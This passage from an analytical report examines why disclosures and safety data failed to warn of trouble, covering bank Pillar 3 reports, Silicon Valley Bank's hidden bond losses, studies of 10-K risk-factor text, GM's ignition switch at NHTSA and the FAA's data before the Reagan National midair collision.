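Creditors may also have had no reason to read banks' disclosures because they expected governments to rescue large banks. Avgouleas (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis and the Disclosure Paradigm in European Financial Regulation*, considers this the main reason that market discipline failed for banks. But rescues usually protect shareholders much less than creditors, so shareholders still had a reason to read the disclosures, and the shares of banks with large off-balance-sheet vehicles did not fall behind those of other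 banks until August 2007.

Min rejects both explanations. He argues that if poor information or hope of a rescue had weakened investors' reactions before the crisis, it should have weakened them during the crisis too, but investors went from indifference to panic within weeks. This argument works better against the rescue explanation than against the information one, because investors can get new information suddenly. They did in July 2007, when the rating agencies downgraded more than 1,000 subprime securities.

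Avgouleas gives complexity as a third reason disclosure failed in the wider market for mortgage securities. Investors often had documents that described the risks, but the securities were too complicated to value, so investors relied on credit ratings they knew were flawed. Fund managers also had reason to buy what their competitors bought. A manager who avoided mortgage securities in 2005 would have earned less than competitors for two years, and might have lost the job before the decision proved right.

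Min puts more weight on who the lenders were. A money market fund that lends for a few weeks wants something it can treat like cash, and studying the borrower would cost more than the small return justifies. Such a lender barely looks at risk while the debt seems safe. Once it has doubts, it stops lending instead of negotiating a higher rate. This explains the sudden change well, but it doesn't explain the calm in the credit default swap market as well, because buyers and sellers there trade risk for a living.

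A shared misjudgement explains more of the evidence than the alternatives do. Investors trusted the same AAA ratings that had reassured Citigroup's own staff. A full third-pillar report early in 2007 would probably have placed the bank's super-senior slices in one of the safest categories. The report would have helped a sceptic work out what Citigroup stood to lose if the ratings were wrong, but there were too few sceptics to move the price of its debt.

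### The reforms of 2009 and 2015

In July 2009 the Basel Committee expanded the parts of the third pillar on securitization and market risk. The first reports had other problems. CEBS found that 12 of the 25 banks it reviewed had published a self-contained report, six had put the material in a section of the annual report, and seven had split it between two documents. Many banks did not show how their models' past predictions compared with actual losses, the information a reader most needs to decide whether to trust a model. When Australian banks published their reports for December 2008, Banking Day's *Quarterly disclosures little read* described them as attracting little attention.

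The Basel Committee rewrote the rules in *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015) because, it wrote, the third pillar had "failed to promote the identification of a bank's material risks" even after the changes of 2009. From the end of 2016, banks had to present the most important figures in fixed tables so that readers could compare banks. They also had to publish their Pillar 3 reports at the same time as their accounts, and a senior officer had to attest in writing that the bank had followed its own controls in preparing the report.

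These changes address comparability, delay and care in preparation, but they do less about a risk that filers and readers both underestimate. The 2015 revision also did not change the section on interest-rate risk outside a bank's trading business, the risk that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

### The loss in Silicon Valley Bank's accounts

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups, which deposited the large sums they raised from investors and spent them over the following years. Few needed to borrow much, so SVB had far more deposits than loans. It put the difference into long-term bonds, mainly government-backed mortgage securities. When start-ups raised record sums in 2020 and 2021, the bank roughly tripled in size and bought most of its bonds while interest rates were very low.

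Almost nobody doubted that these bonds would be repaid, but their market value depended on interest rates. A bond that cost $100 might pay $1.60 a year for ten years and then return the $100. If similar new bonds start paying 4 percent, the old bond's price falls to about $80.50, because at that price a buyer also earns 4 percent.

Whether this fall appears in a bank's accounts depends on how the bank classifies the bond. A bond classified as "available for sale" appears on the balance sheet at its market price, so a fall in that price reduces reported equity. If the bank intends to keep the bond until it is repaid, it can classify it as "held to maturity" and report it at roughly what it paid. The market value appears only in the notes to the accounts.

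At the end of 2022, SVB carried its held-to-maturity bonds on its balance sheet at $91.3 billion. Their market value was $76.2 billion, so the unrecorded loss was about $15.2 billion (the figures are rounded). Subtracting that loss from the bank's reported total equity of $16.3 billion leaves about $1.1 billion to support nearly $200 billion of assets. Leverage (assets divided by equity) was 13 on the reported figures and more than 170 on the adjusted ones.

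This calculation is slightly too harsh, because a bank that sells at a loss can use the loss to reduce its future taxes. That might have saved SVB about a quarter of the amount, if it had survived to earn a profit. But the figures for three months earlier were worse. Comati points out in *Anatomy of a Supervisory Failure* that the unrecorded loss at one stage exceeded the bank's equity.

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of its other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Its annual report had come out on February 24, but a reader could have done the same calculation with the quarterly report from early November. Under the strict rule for dating a warning, the lead time was therefore about four months.

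### The case for held-to-maturity accounting

Some critics concluded that banks should record all their bonds at market value. There is a serious argument for the existing treatment, because a bank that keeps the $100 bond for ten years will get its $100 back. If it had to record a loss of $19.50 now and regain it year by year, its accounts would show a fall and a recovery that never affected its cash. The bank still loses from its mistake, but the loss comes as ten years of low interest income.

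Valuing only a bank's bonds at market prices can also mislead, because its deposits change in value too. When new bonds pay 4 percent, a deposit that pays no interest becomes a very cheap source of money for the bank. Accounts do not record this gain, so if they recorded the loss on the bonds, a bank with loyal depositors could appear insolvent when it was able to carry on.

All of this depends on the depositors staying. SVB's depositors were businesses, and most had far more than the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. Rosengren and Comati (2026), in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, calculate that 94 percent of its domestic deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. If such depositors leave, the bank loses its cheap funding just when it has to sell bonds. The accounting rules make this worse, because a bank that sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds early normally has to value the rest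 at market prices. SVB's first sale of these bonds would have put the whole loss into its accounts.

SVB also seems to have used the classification to avoid showing losses. In 2014, as the Federal Reserve wound down the bond purchases that had kept rates low, the bank moved $5.4 billion of bonds to held-to-maturity and gave little explanation. By the time it failed, only about a fifth of its bonds were classified as available for sale. Rosengren and Comati infer from the timing that managers knew about the risk. The inference is reasonable, although many other banks also reclassified bonds in those years.

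### Who noticed

On January 18, 2023, 51 days before regulators closed SVB, the hedge fund manager William Martin used the bank's September figures to point out on Twitter that its unrecorded loss was larger than its common equity. He had used only public documents, and he had a strong financial motive to publicize what he found because he was betting against SVB's shares. Supporters of disclosure hope investors will act this way. But SVB's shares rose over the next two weeks, after it reported its annual results.

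By then the bank had stopped publishing one of the most useful figures, an estimate of how a change in interest rates would affect the economic value of its equity (the value of its assets minus that of its debts and deposits). In its annual report for 2021, the bank estimated that a rise of two percentage points would cut this value by more than a quarter. Its report for 2022 gave only the effect on interest income, which the bank expected higher rates to increase. American securities rules let companies choose between methods of showing this kind of risk.

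Most credit analysts missed the danger at SVB. Rosengren and Comati found that the bank's credit ratings hardly changed before it failed in March 2023. They also tested two standard models for predicting default, and neither gave a useful warning because both relied on accounting values that left out the loss.

SVB's share price was harder to interpret. The shares peaked in November 2021 and had lost more than two-thirds of their value by the end of 2022, and Rosengren and Comati argue that supervisors should have asked why. They also compared the shares' daily movements with an index dominated by technology companies. From July 2020 the shares responded about twice as strongly to that index as before, which they treat as an early sign of trouble. These movements are weak evidence of the risk from SVB's bonds. Its customers were technology firms, so its shares would have fallen with the technology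 market whatever bonds it held. The shares also kept rising for 16 months after they became more sensitive to the index.

A reader also had to combine SVB's share of uninsured deposits with its share of assets in held-to-maturity bonds to see what was special about the bank. Among American banks with assets of $10 billion to $250 billion, Deutsche Bank's American trust company had a higher share of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, at 96 percent. One of Charles Schwab's banks had 61 percent of its assets in held-to-maturity bonds, compared with SVB's 44 percent. Both survived. In the tables that Rosengren and Comati give for that date, SVB is the only bank in the top ten on both measures. Of the other nine banks with the highest shares of uninsured deposits, Signature and First Republic also failed in spring 2023. None of the other nine with the highest shares of held-to-maturity bonds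 failed then.

### What the supervisors knew

Supervisors had confidential figures as well as the public ones. Each year they rated SVB from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six aspects of its condition. From 2017 to 2021 they gave it a 1 for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, and a 2 for everything else. In August 2022 they lowered its management and overall ratings to 3, and its liquidity rating to 2, which still meant satisfactory. The rating for sensitivity to market risk, which covers interest rates, stayed at 2 until the bank failed.

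Supervisors saw part of the danger. In November 2022 they formally criticized how SVB managed interest-rate risk. The next month they noted in an internal memo that the bank would have a problem if it had to sell its bonds to cover unexpected withdrawals. Its clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year.

Reviews by the Federal Reserve and the GAO mostly blamed supervisors for moving too slowly in SVB's final year. Rosengren and Comati think this misses the main failure. SVB had relied on uninsured business deposits and long-term bonds since it passed $10 billion in assets in 2008, and for its last ten years its share of uninsured deposits was close to the 99th percentile for regional banks. In their view, supervisors respond when a bank loses money, though the problem is easier to correct when the bank takes the risk. By late 2022 SVB had no good options, since selling the bonds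 would have exposed the loss and keeping them left it open to a run.

Rosengren was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston until 2021, so he has direct experience of this kind of supervision, but his argument benefits from hindsight. SVB's unrecorded losses were already unusually large relative to its equity before the pandemic, and they disappeared when rates fell in 2020. A supervisor who had forced the bank to sell its long-term bonds in 2018 would have looked wrong two years later. Shareholders had little reason to complain either, having earned a total return of 2,745 percent between 2009 and November 2021, according to Comati. Still, a supervisor could have objected without predicting interest rates, by asking what would happen if they rose sharply, as stress tests are meant to do.

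When SVB failed in 2023, it was not yet subject to the stress tests and stronger liquidity requirements that Congress had ordered for large banks after the 2008 crisis. Those rules originally covered banks with more than $50 billion in assets. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress in 2015 to raise that limit, citing the bank's "low risk profile". In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks above $100 billion. SVB passed $100 billion in 2021, but the Federal Reserve's transition rules delayed the requirements.

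The Federal Reserve had another chance to impose conditions in 2021, when SVB applied to buy Boston Private, a bank for wealthy customers that also had many uninsured deposits. The Board of Governors had to consider whether the purchase would endanger financial stability. It approved the deal that June without requiring a liquidity stress test.

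## Whether risk-factor sections in annual reports predict trouble

William Martin spotted Silicon Valley Bank's hidden loss in public documents, but we can't tell how often such warnings come true from the case of a bank already known to have collapsed. Researchers have tried to find out by studying thousands of companies, including those where nothing went wrong. Many have focused on the section of the annual report where a company must describe its risks in words.

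### What a company has to list

American companies list their risk factors in Item 1A of the annual report, Form 10-K. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the practice dates back to 1964, when the SEC advised sellers of speculative securities to summarize the main risks in short paragraphs. The SEC made this a rule for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Companies had to discuss "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Each risk needs its own heading, but companies don't have to estimate its likelihood or cost.

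Long lists of risk factors can help protect companies from lawsuits. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a court can dismiss a suit over a failed forecast if the company accompanied the forecast with adequate warnings, and a 1995 statute offers similar protection. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) explains that legal teams therefore advise companies to list every generic hazard, from geopolitical tension to natural disasters. The lists also tend to grow. Nelson and Pritchard, cited in Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen's *Lazy Prices* (2018), found that companies revised their warnings more when the danger of lawsuits rose but did not remove them when it fell.

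The SEC has repeatedly objected to generic risk factors. One of its reviewers told the building-materials company Eagle Materials that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". According to *Has the Risk Factors Section Become Shorter?* (2021), amendments adopted in 2020 made companies move generic risks to the end of the section and add a summary if the section ran past 15 pages. In January 2026, SEC chair Atkins invited proposals for cutting immaterial disclosures (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes his complaint that companies list nearly every contingency "to guard against hindsight litigation".

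A risk-factor section is useful as a warning only if it helps readers who already know the company's accounting ratios and share price to predict trouble. Even then, three claims need separate evidence: that the text contains information, that investors use it promptly, and that it identifies failing companies early enough for somebody to act.

### Turning words into numbers

To test these claims on thousands of reports, researchers first have to convert the text into numbers. The simplest method is to count words such as "risk" or "uncertain" from a fixed list. Campbell and colleagues did this in 2014 with a long dictionary of risk-related words.

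Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specifically companies worded their risk factors. Their software counted names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two names in nine words and scores 0.22, while a sentence about "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" scores zero.

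Cohen and colleagues measured how much a report had changed from the previous year's. One of their four measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, so they score 0.83. The first sentence and "We expect weakness in sales" share two out of eight, so they score 0.25.

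These measures are crude. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" in the first sentence reverses its meaning, but the two versions still score 0.67. The measures can work anyway because companies copy most of the text from year to year, so an edit suggests that someone had a reason to make it.

### Whether the listed risks are real

Campbell and colleagues examined whether companies' reports filed between 2005 and 2009 described the risks those companies faced. According to Hope and colleagues' summary, companies with more debt wrote more about debt, and those whose shares had been more volatile wrote more about company-specific risks. This is evidence that the section is not pure boilerplate, though a reader who has already seen the balance sheet learns little from a long passage about debt.

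Campbell and colleagues also found that companies that used more risk words had more volatile shares afterwards, even after allowing for past volatility. The text therefore added some information to past prices. But volatile shares can rise as well as fall, so this does not show that the text predicted trouble.

Later work suggests that which risks a company lists matters more than how many words it uses. Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, tracked the risk-factor headings that companies added or deleted from 2006 to 2019. Investors paid a smaller premium to insure against swings in the share price when a company changed more headings, which suggests they were less uncertain about its risk. Total word counts showed no such relationship. Lyle and colleagues also cite Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, who found that risk factors became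 less informative after 2008.

The order in which companies list their risks is informative too. In *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K*, Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026) studied warnings about credit and about goodwill, the amount a company paid for an acquired business above the value of its identifiable assets. Companies that put these warnings nearer the top were more likely to suffer credit downgrades, bankruptcies or goodwill write-downs. The order helped predict these events even after the researchers accounted for the wording and other common measures of risk.

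It makes sense that the order in which a company lists its risks is informative, because the company gets most of its legal protection from including a risk at all and has less reason to disguise which ones worry it most. The SEC recommends listing risks by importance but does not require it. If it did, or if investors began trading on the order, lawyers would probably take more interest in it, and the order might become less informative.

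### How quickly investors react

Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more, and trading volume was higher, in the three days around a filing with more specific risk factors. As a check, they matched the wording of 2006 reports with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and the relationship disappeared. It was also absent among companies that had more to lose by telling competitors about their business. These companies generally wrote less specific warnings.

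The study measured the size of the price movement, not its direction. It shows that investors noticed something in the reports, but not that they correctly identified which companies were heading for trouble.

Cohen and colleagues did test direction, using all American annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by how much their latest report differed from the equivalent report from a year earlier. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group whose reports had changed least and betting against the group whose reports had changed most.

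This strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month, depending on the measure of similarity and the adjustment for other influences on returns. It earned up to 1.88 points a month, or more than 22 percent a year, when the researchers compared only the risk-factor sections. They call their results for separate sections suggestive rather than definitive. They classified 86 percent of the changes as negative in tone.

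On average, share prices barely reacted when the reports came out. The difference in returns built up over the following months, as the bad news emerged from other sources. This is the best evidence in these studies that the text contained information missing from market prices. It is also evidence that investors were slow to use that information.

"Lazy Prices" uses Baxter International, a medical products company, as its main example. Baxter's report of February 23, 2010, mentioned its Colleague infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs and fluids, almost three times as often as the previous year's report. It also changed a warning about possible "additional charges" to one about "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move in response. The New York Times reported on April 24 that the Food and Drug Administration was tightening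 its rules on such pumps, and on May 4 that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20 percent in the two weeks around the articles.

The filing preceded the report of the recall by 70 days. But a reader in February could have learned only that Baxter was more worried about a pump it had already warned about. Cohen and colleagues also knew the outcome when they chose the example.

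Their finding can be reconciled with the quick reaction that Hope and colleagues observed, because it is easier to notice a sentence that gives specifics than one that has changed since the last report. The average 10-K has about 44,000 words, and investors download a typical one from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it appears, though some read it elsewhere. When more investors downloaded both the new report and the previous one, prices reacted sooner and the later returns were weaker. The later returns also came mainly from companies that did not explicitly compare the current year with the previous one.

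These profits may shrink. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published ways of predicting returns and found that profits were 58 percent lower after publication. At that rate, 0.58 points a month would fall to about 0.24. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) found that about half of the predictability lasts beyond the period in which researchers discovered it. Some of the decline may have come from investors starting to read the reports more carefully, which would be good news for disclosure.

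Disclosure may also soften bad news by bringing it out earlier. Richter (2023), in *Early disclosure of risks can reduce decline in stocks, study finds*, summarizes research that linked mandatory risk-factor disclosure to a lower chance of a large fall in the share price. The research used nearly 35,000 annual observations of companies from 1996 to 2013. That period includes the 2008 crisis, so it is hard to be sure how much of the difference came from the disclosure rule.

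### Picking out the companies that will fail

An investor can profit across hundreds of companies from a signal that is right slightly more often than it is wrong, but a supervisor or lender trying to prevent a failure needs to know which company to examine.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, tested whether the text of annual reports predicts bankruptcy, using 40,475 reports for the years 2010 to 2021. Only 128 of them, or 0.32 percent, were followed by a bankruptcy within a year. They started with a model that used five accounting measures: size, debt, liquidity, profit and cash flow. They then added a score based on phrases about financial distress.

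The score has five groups of phrases, such as those about debt or about operating losses. A severe phrase earns 4 points, a moderate one 2 and a mild one 1, while a reassuring phrase subtracts 1.5. A formula then converts each group's points to a scale from 0 to 100, on which each extra phrase adds less than the one before:

group score = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.28 × points))

A report with one severe, one moderate and one reassuring phrase in the same group gets 4.5 points, which gives a group score of about 72. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. Each phrase counts in at most three paragraphs, to limit the effect of boilerplate.

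Zhang and colleagues judged the models mainly by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen report that preceded a bankruptcy than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On reports kept aside for testing, the accounting model scored 0.832, and adding the text raised this to 0.902.

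This is a substantial improvement, but the AUC doesn't show how many healthy companies the model would flag. The test set had about 7,650 reports, of which 34 preceded a bankruptcy. The riskiest tenth of the ranking included 15 of the 34 when the model used only accounting data, and 22 when it also used the text. A supervisor who investigated that tenth would look at about 765 reports to find 22 failures. That might be reasonable if an analyst can review each report in an afternoon, but not if the companies flagged would have their credit cut off.

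The reports usually came out some time before the bankruptcies. When Zhang and colleagues excluded bankruptcies in the first 30 days after a report, the text improved the ranking by about the same amount. When they trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, the text improved the ranking less, from 0.842 to 0.888.

The accounting model may have been too easy to beat. Debt as a share of assets is exactly 0.250 at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the sample, which suggests that many values are a default filled in for missing data. A simplified version of a well-known bankruptcy formula did worse than guessing on the same data, with an AUC of 0.454. If the accounting data were poor, some of the text's apparent benefit may come from substituting for accounting figures that a careful analyst would have had.

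The models also left out share prices. Many of the severe phrases, such as "substantial doubt" about a company's ability to continue, describe firms whose share prices had probably already fallen. The text came from the business description and the managers' discussion of results as well as the risk factors in Item 1A, so the models' predictive power can't be attributed to the risk factors alone. The study supports using annual reports to decide which firms to examine first, but it does not establish that the reports reveal failures the market has missed.

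### Shocks that nobody listed

A company can list only the dangers its managers can imagine and take seriously. Citigroup's staff thought its super-senior mortgage securities were nearly riskless, so they had no reason to list these securities as a top danger, and software could not have found in the report a concern they did not have.

A model that ranks companies against one another also can't detect a danger that raises the risk for all of them equally. If every company became three times as likely to fail, the ranking and its AUC could stay the same.

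Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Narrative Risk Disclosures*, used software to look for risks shared across companies' reports. The software grouped words that tend to appear together into topics, then measured how closely each company's topics matched those of the whole market. From 2005 to 2018, shares in the fifth of companies with the closest match returned 5.4 to 8.9 percentage points a year more than shares in the fifth with the weakest. Bai and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for risks that investors cannot avoid by owning many different shares.

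The method could help with emerging dangers such as pandemics, which may not show up in past share prices. But it detects a shared risk by finding that many companies write about it, so it misses any shock that no company mentions. If every company mentions a shock every year, the reports don't help predict when it might happen.

Atkins has proposed moving common hazards out of annual reports and into a general repository, according to Foley & Lardner. Reports would be shorter, and the risks specific to each company would be easier to find. But if companies no longer chose which common hazards to list, researchers would lose some of the differences between reports that Bai and colleagues used to measure exposure to those hazards.

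### Who exposes fraud

All of these methods rely on the company's report being honest enough to analyse. Fraud is a harder test because the report's writers are trying to mislead readers.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each one to light. In 152 cases it was somebody other than the company's own management or board:

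| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, and analysts are the groups most likely to have worked from published accounts. Together they exposed a little over a quarter of the cases. That share probably overstates the role of filings, because both groups also use other sources and because Dyck and colleagues credited a short seller whenever bets against a company had risen unusually far before the news broke, even if nobody had spoken publicly.

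Journalists' share of the count rises to 24 percent when frauds with larger fines and settlements are given more weight. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

The sample is a limited benchmark for risk factors because it ends before the SEC required them in annual reports and includes only frauds that somebody discovered. Published accounts may also have helped people confirm suspicions that began elsewhere. Still, employees and industry regulators, who come across evidence in their ordinary work, exposed 30 percent of the cases, so a regulator looking for deliberate concealment would be unwise to rely on filings alone.

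Employees also respond to incentives. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Most whistleblowers could not expect such a reward. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

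## Safety data that agencies collected and did not analyse

Safety agencies collect evidence deliberately and in bulk, but two American agencies each held data on a deadly hazard for years without acting on it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received its first complaints about a faulty General Motors ignition switch in 2003, eleven years before GM recalled the cars. The FAA had records of close calls between helicopters and airliners near Washington's Reagan National Airport long before January 29, 2025, when two aircraft collided there, killing 67 people.

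### What carmakers send to NHTSA

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after the Firestone tyre deaths. The act let NHTSA require carmakers to file "early warning" data that might reveal a defect.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit that followed the GM recall, describes what carmakers report to NHTSA each quarter. They send only counts of customer complaints, warranty claims and property damage, so NHTSA might learn that a model had 40 steering complaints but not what went wrong in any of them. They send some technical reports from the field in full, and they must report every death or injury claim.

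Carmakers sort the incidents they report to NHTSA under 24 codes, such as steering, air bags or fire, although an average car has more than 15,000 components. A fault in an air bag part mounted in a seat could go under air bags, seats or electrical. If no code fits, the company decides whether to report the incident, unless it involves a death or injury claim. NHTSA's analysts usually declined to advise companies on which code to use. Some companies wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead of "fire".

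NHTSA rarely checked the data it received. It had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that he relied on the "honor system". One company left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff called the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012 but never got a full explanation, and the agency took no action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. The auditors did not name the company, but the details match Honda, which agreed in January 2015 to pay $70 million for under-reporting since 2003.

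### How NHTSA screened the data

The defects office relied mainly on voluntary complaints from the public. It received nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day. One employee read them all and spent roughly half the day on other duties, which left about 45 seconds for each complaint. The employee passed about a tenth of them to eight specialists.

A separate team of four handled the data that carmakers had to submit, using statistical tests to look for unusual numbers. The auditors' outside experts found a basic flaw in the team's use of these tests. NHTSA had not worked out what the results would look like if no car had a defect.

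As an invented example, suppose the team tests 300 models under each of 24 codes every quarter, and each of those 7,200 tests has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. The team should expect about 72 alarms a quarter even if every car is sound. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether 80 alarms are normal or a cause for concern. The staff who interpreted the real results told the auditors that they had no training in statistics.

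### The ignition switch

A knock from the driver's knee could turn the GM switch from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which could cause a crash. The air bags also stopped working, so they would not protect the driver in that crash.

In September 2003 a Saturn Ion driver told NHTSA that the engine had cut out three times after a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In its own filings, GM put one employee's account of the fault under engines, another's under electrical systems and a technical bulletin under steering. *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (Scovel 2015), the inspector general's testimony to the Senate, suggested that GM's choice of categories may have masked a trend.

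In February 2007, after a fatal crash in which a Chevrolet Cobalt hit trees and its air bags did not open, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off. The trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" and disabled the air bags. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report in June, attached to a death claim that GM had coded as involving none of the listed systems. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. NHTSA's own crash investigators had suggested the same cause, among others, in a report in April, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed it. Under the strict rule for dating a warning, NHTSA was therefore warned almost seven years before the recall.

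In September 2007 a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The proposal did not mention the ignition switch. A panel rejected it in November without recording why. Staff later said the panel had blamed drivers not wearing seat belts and cars leaving the road. An air bag investigator had also found that the two models drew complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended the panel's meeting, called it "one we want to jump on", and the panel asked staff to keep monitoring the problem.

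Comparing the models with similar cars was sensible, but the comparison relied on complaints. In 2011 NHTSA analysts compared 22 models with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints, but it ranked fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the reports that carmakers had to file. These rankings seem to use raw counts, which would tend to place popular cars higher. Even so, the mandatory reports gave NHTSA a reason to look at the Cobalt again that the complaints did not.

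In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Over the next two years it filed 13 air bag reports on Cobalts that auditors thought might concern the ignition switch. NHTSA staff read one of them before the recall, and noticed only after the recall that the software had skipped the others.

GM announced the first recall on February 7, 2014. Its compensation fund eventually approved 124 death claims. GM later admitted that it had known about the danger from the spring of 2012 and had not told NHTSA, and it paid $900 million to settle the criminal case. GM therefore also did not report truthfully, but the concealment it admitted began about five years after NHTSA had received the trooper's report, which described both the fault and its effect on the air bags.

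### Close calls over the Potomac

The FAA's helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac beside Reagan National Airport, and helicopters on it had to stay at or below 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33 descended across this route. On a normal approach, they passed only about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the bank, and the gap was smaller further out over the river. Controllers relied on "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to stay clear.

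On the night of the collision, an Army helicopter crew twice told the tower that they had an approaching American Airlines jet in sight. The helicopter hit the jet at about 278 feet, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

Five weeks later, the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) reported that airlines made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions in that period, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

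The larger number exaggerates the danger, because two pilots almost a mile apart may have seen each other and followed the rules. The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss. They happened about twice a month, always while an airliner was arriving. Analysts calculated these counts from radar data after the crash, so nobody had filed them as a warning beforehand.

People had also reported close calls, through at least five other systems:

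| System | Who reports | Status | Close calls near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Airline pilots | Voluntary | 85 (February 2020 to October 2024) |
| Air Traffic Safety Action Program | Controllers | Voluntary | 26 (January 2011 to August 2023) |
| Mandatory Occurrence Reports | Controllers | Required | 90 (March 2013 to March 2024) |
| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and controllers | Listed as required | 30, not all with helicopters (1987 to March 2021) |
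| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation | Voluntary | 33 (1988 to 2024) |
| Army near-miss reports | Army personnel | Voluntary | None (October 2019 to February 2025) |

The 85 pilots' reports and the 85 radar encounters are separate counts that happen to match. The near-midair system's status is also less clear than the table suggests, because the NTSB lists the system as required but notes that no regulation obliges pilots to report a near miss.

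Some of these reports described the actual hazard, unlike most of the pilots' reports about the 737 MAX. In July 2015 someone reported a near miss between a helicopter and an airliner circling to land on runway 33. In April 2024 a pilot who had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter without warning from controllers asked for better separation from the river traffic. But such reports were easy to overlook, because the 85 from pilots were among 16,116 about the airport and the 90 from controllers were among 172,518.

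### What the controllers proposed

Controllers at the airport saw the problem without a database. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in May 2013, in the same area as the later collision, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy's statement to Congress, reports that they repeated the recommendation in later years. Group members could not recall senior managers ever explaining why they had not adopted it.

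The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground and its chart specification did not include hotspots. The agency's rules called for an annual review of the chart, but it could not produce a record of any review.

In January 2026 the NTSB adopted a probable cause that first blamed the FAA for placing the helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review the routes and the available data, and failing to act on recommendations. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also attributes the collision to the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. It lists poor data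 sharing as a contributing factor.

### Why so much data produced no warning

The FAA's explanation is that its national monitoring had not shown Reagan National to be unusual, which was true on one important measure. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can issue commands to climb or descend. It issued 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th of 257.

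But the system gives no such orders to an airliner descending below 900 feet, so this measure missed encounters close to the runway. It still issues a milder traffic alert below that height, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record those alerts for later analysis. The FAA's wider comparisons combined all traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately. FAA officials acknowledged after the crash that they had missed the risk.

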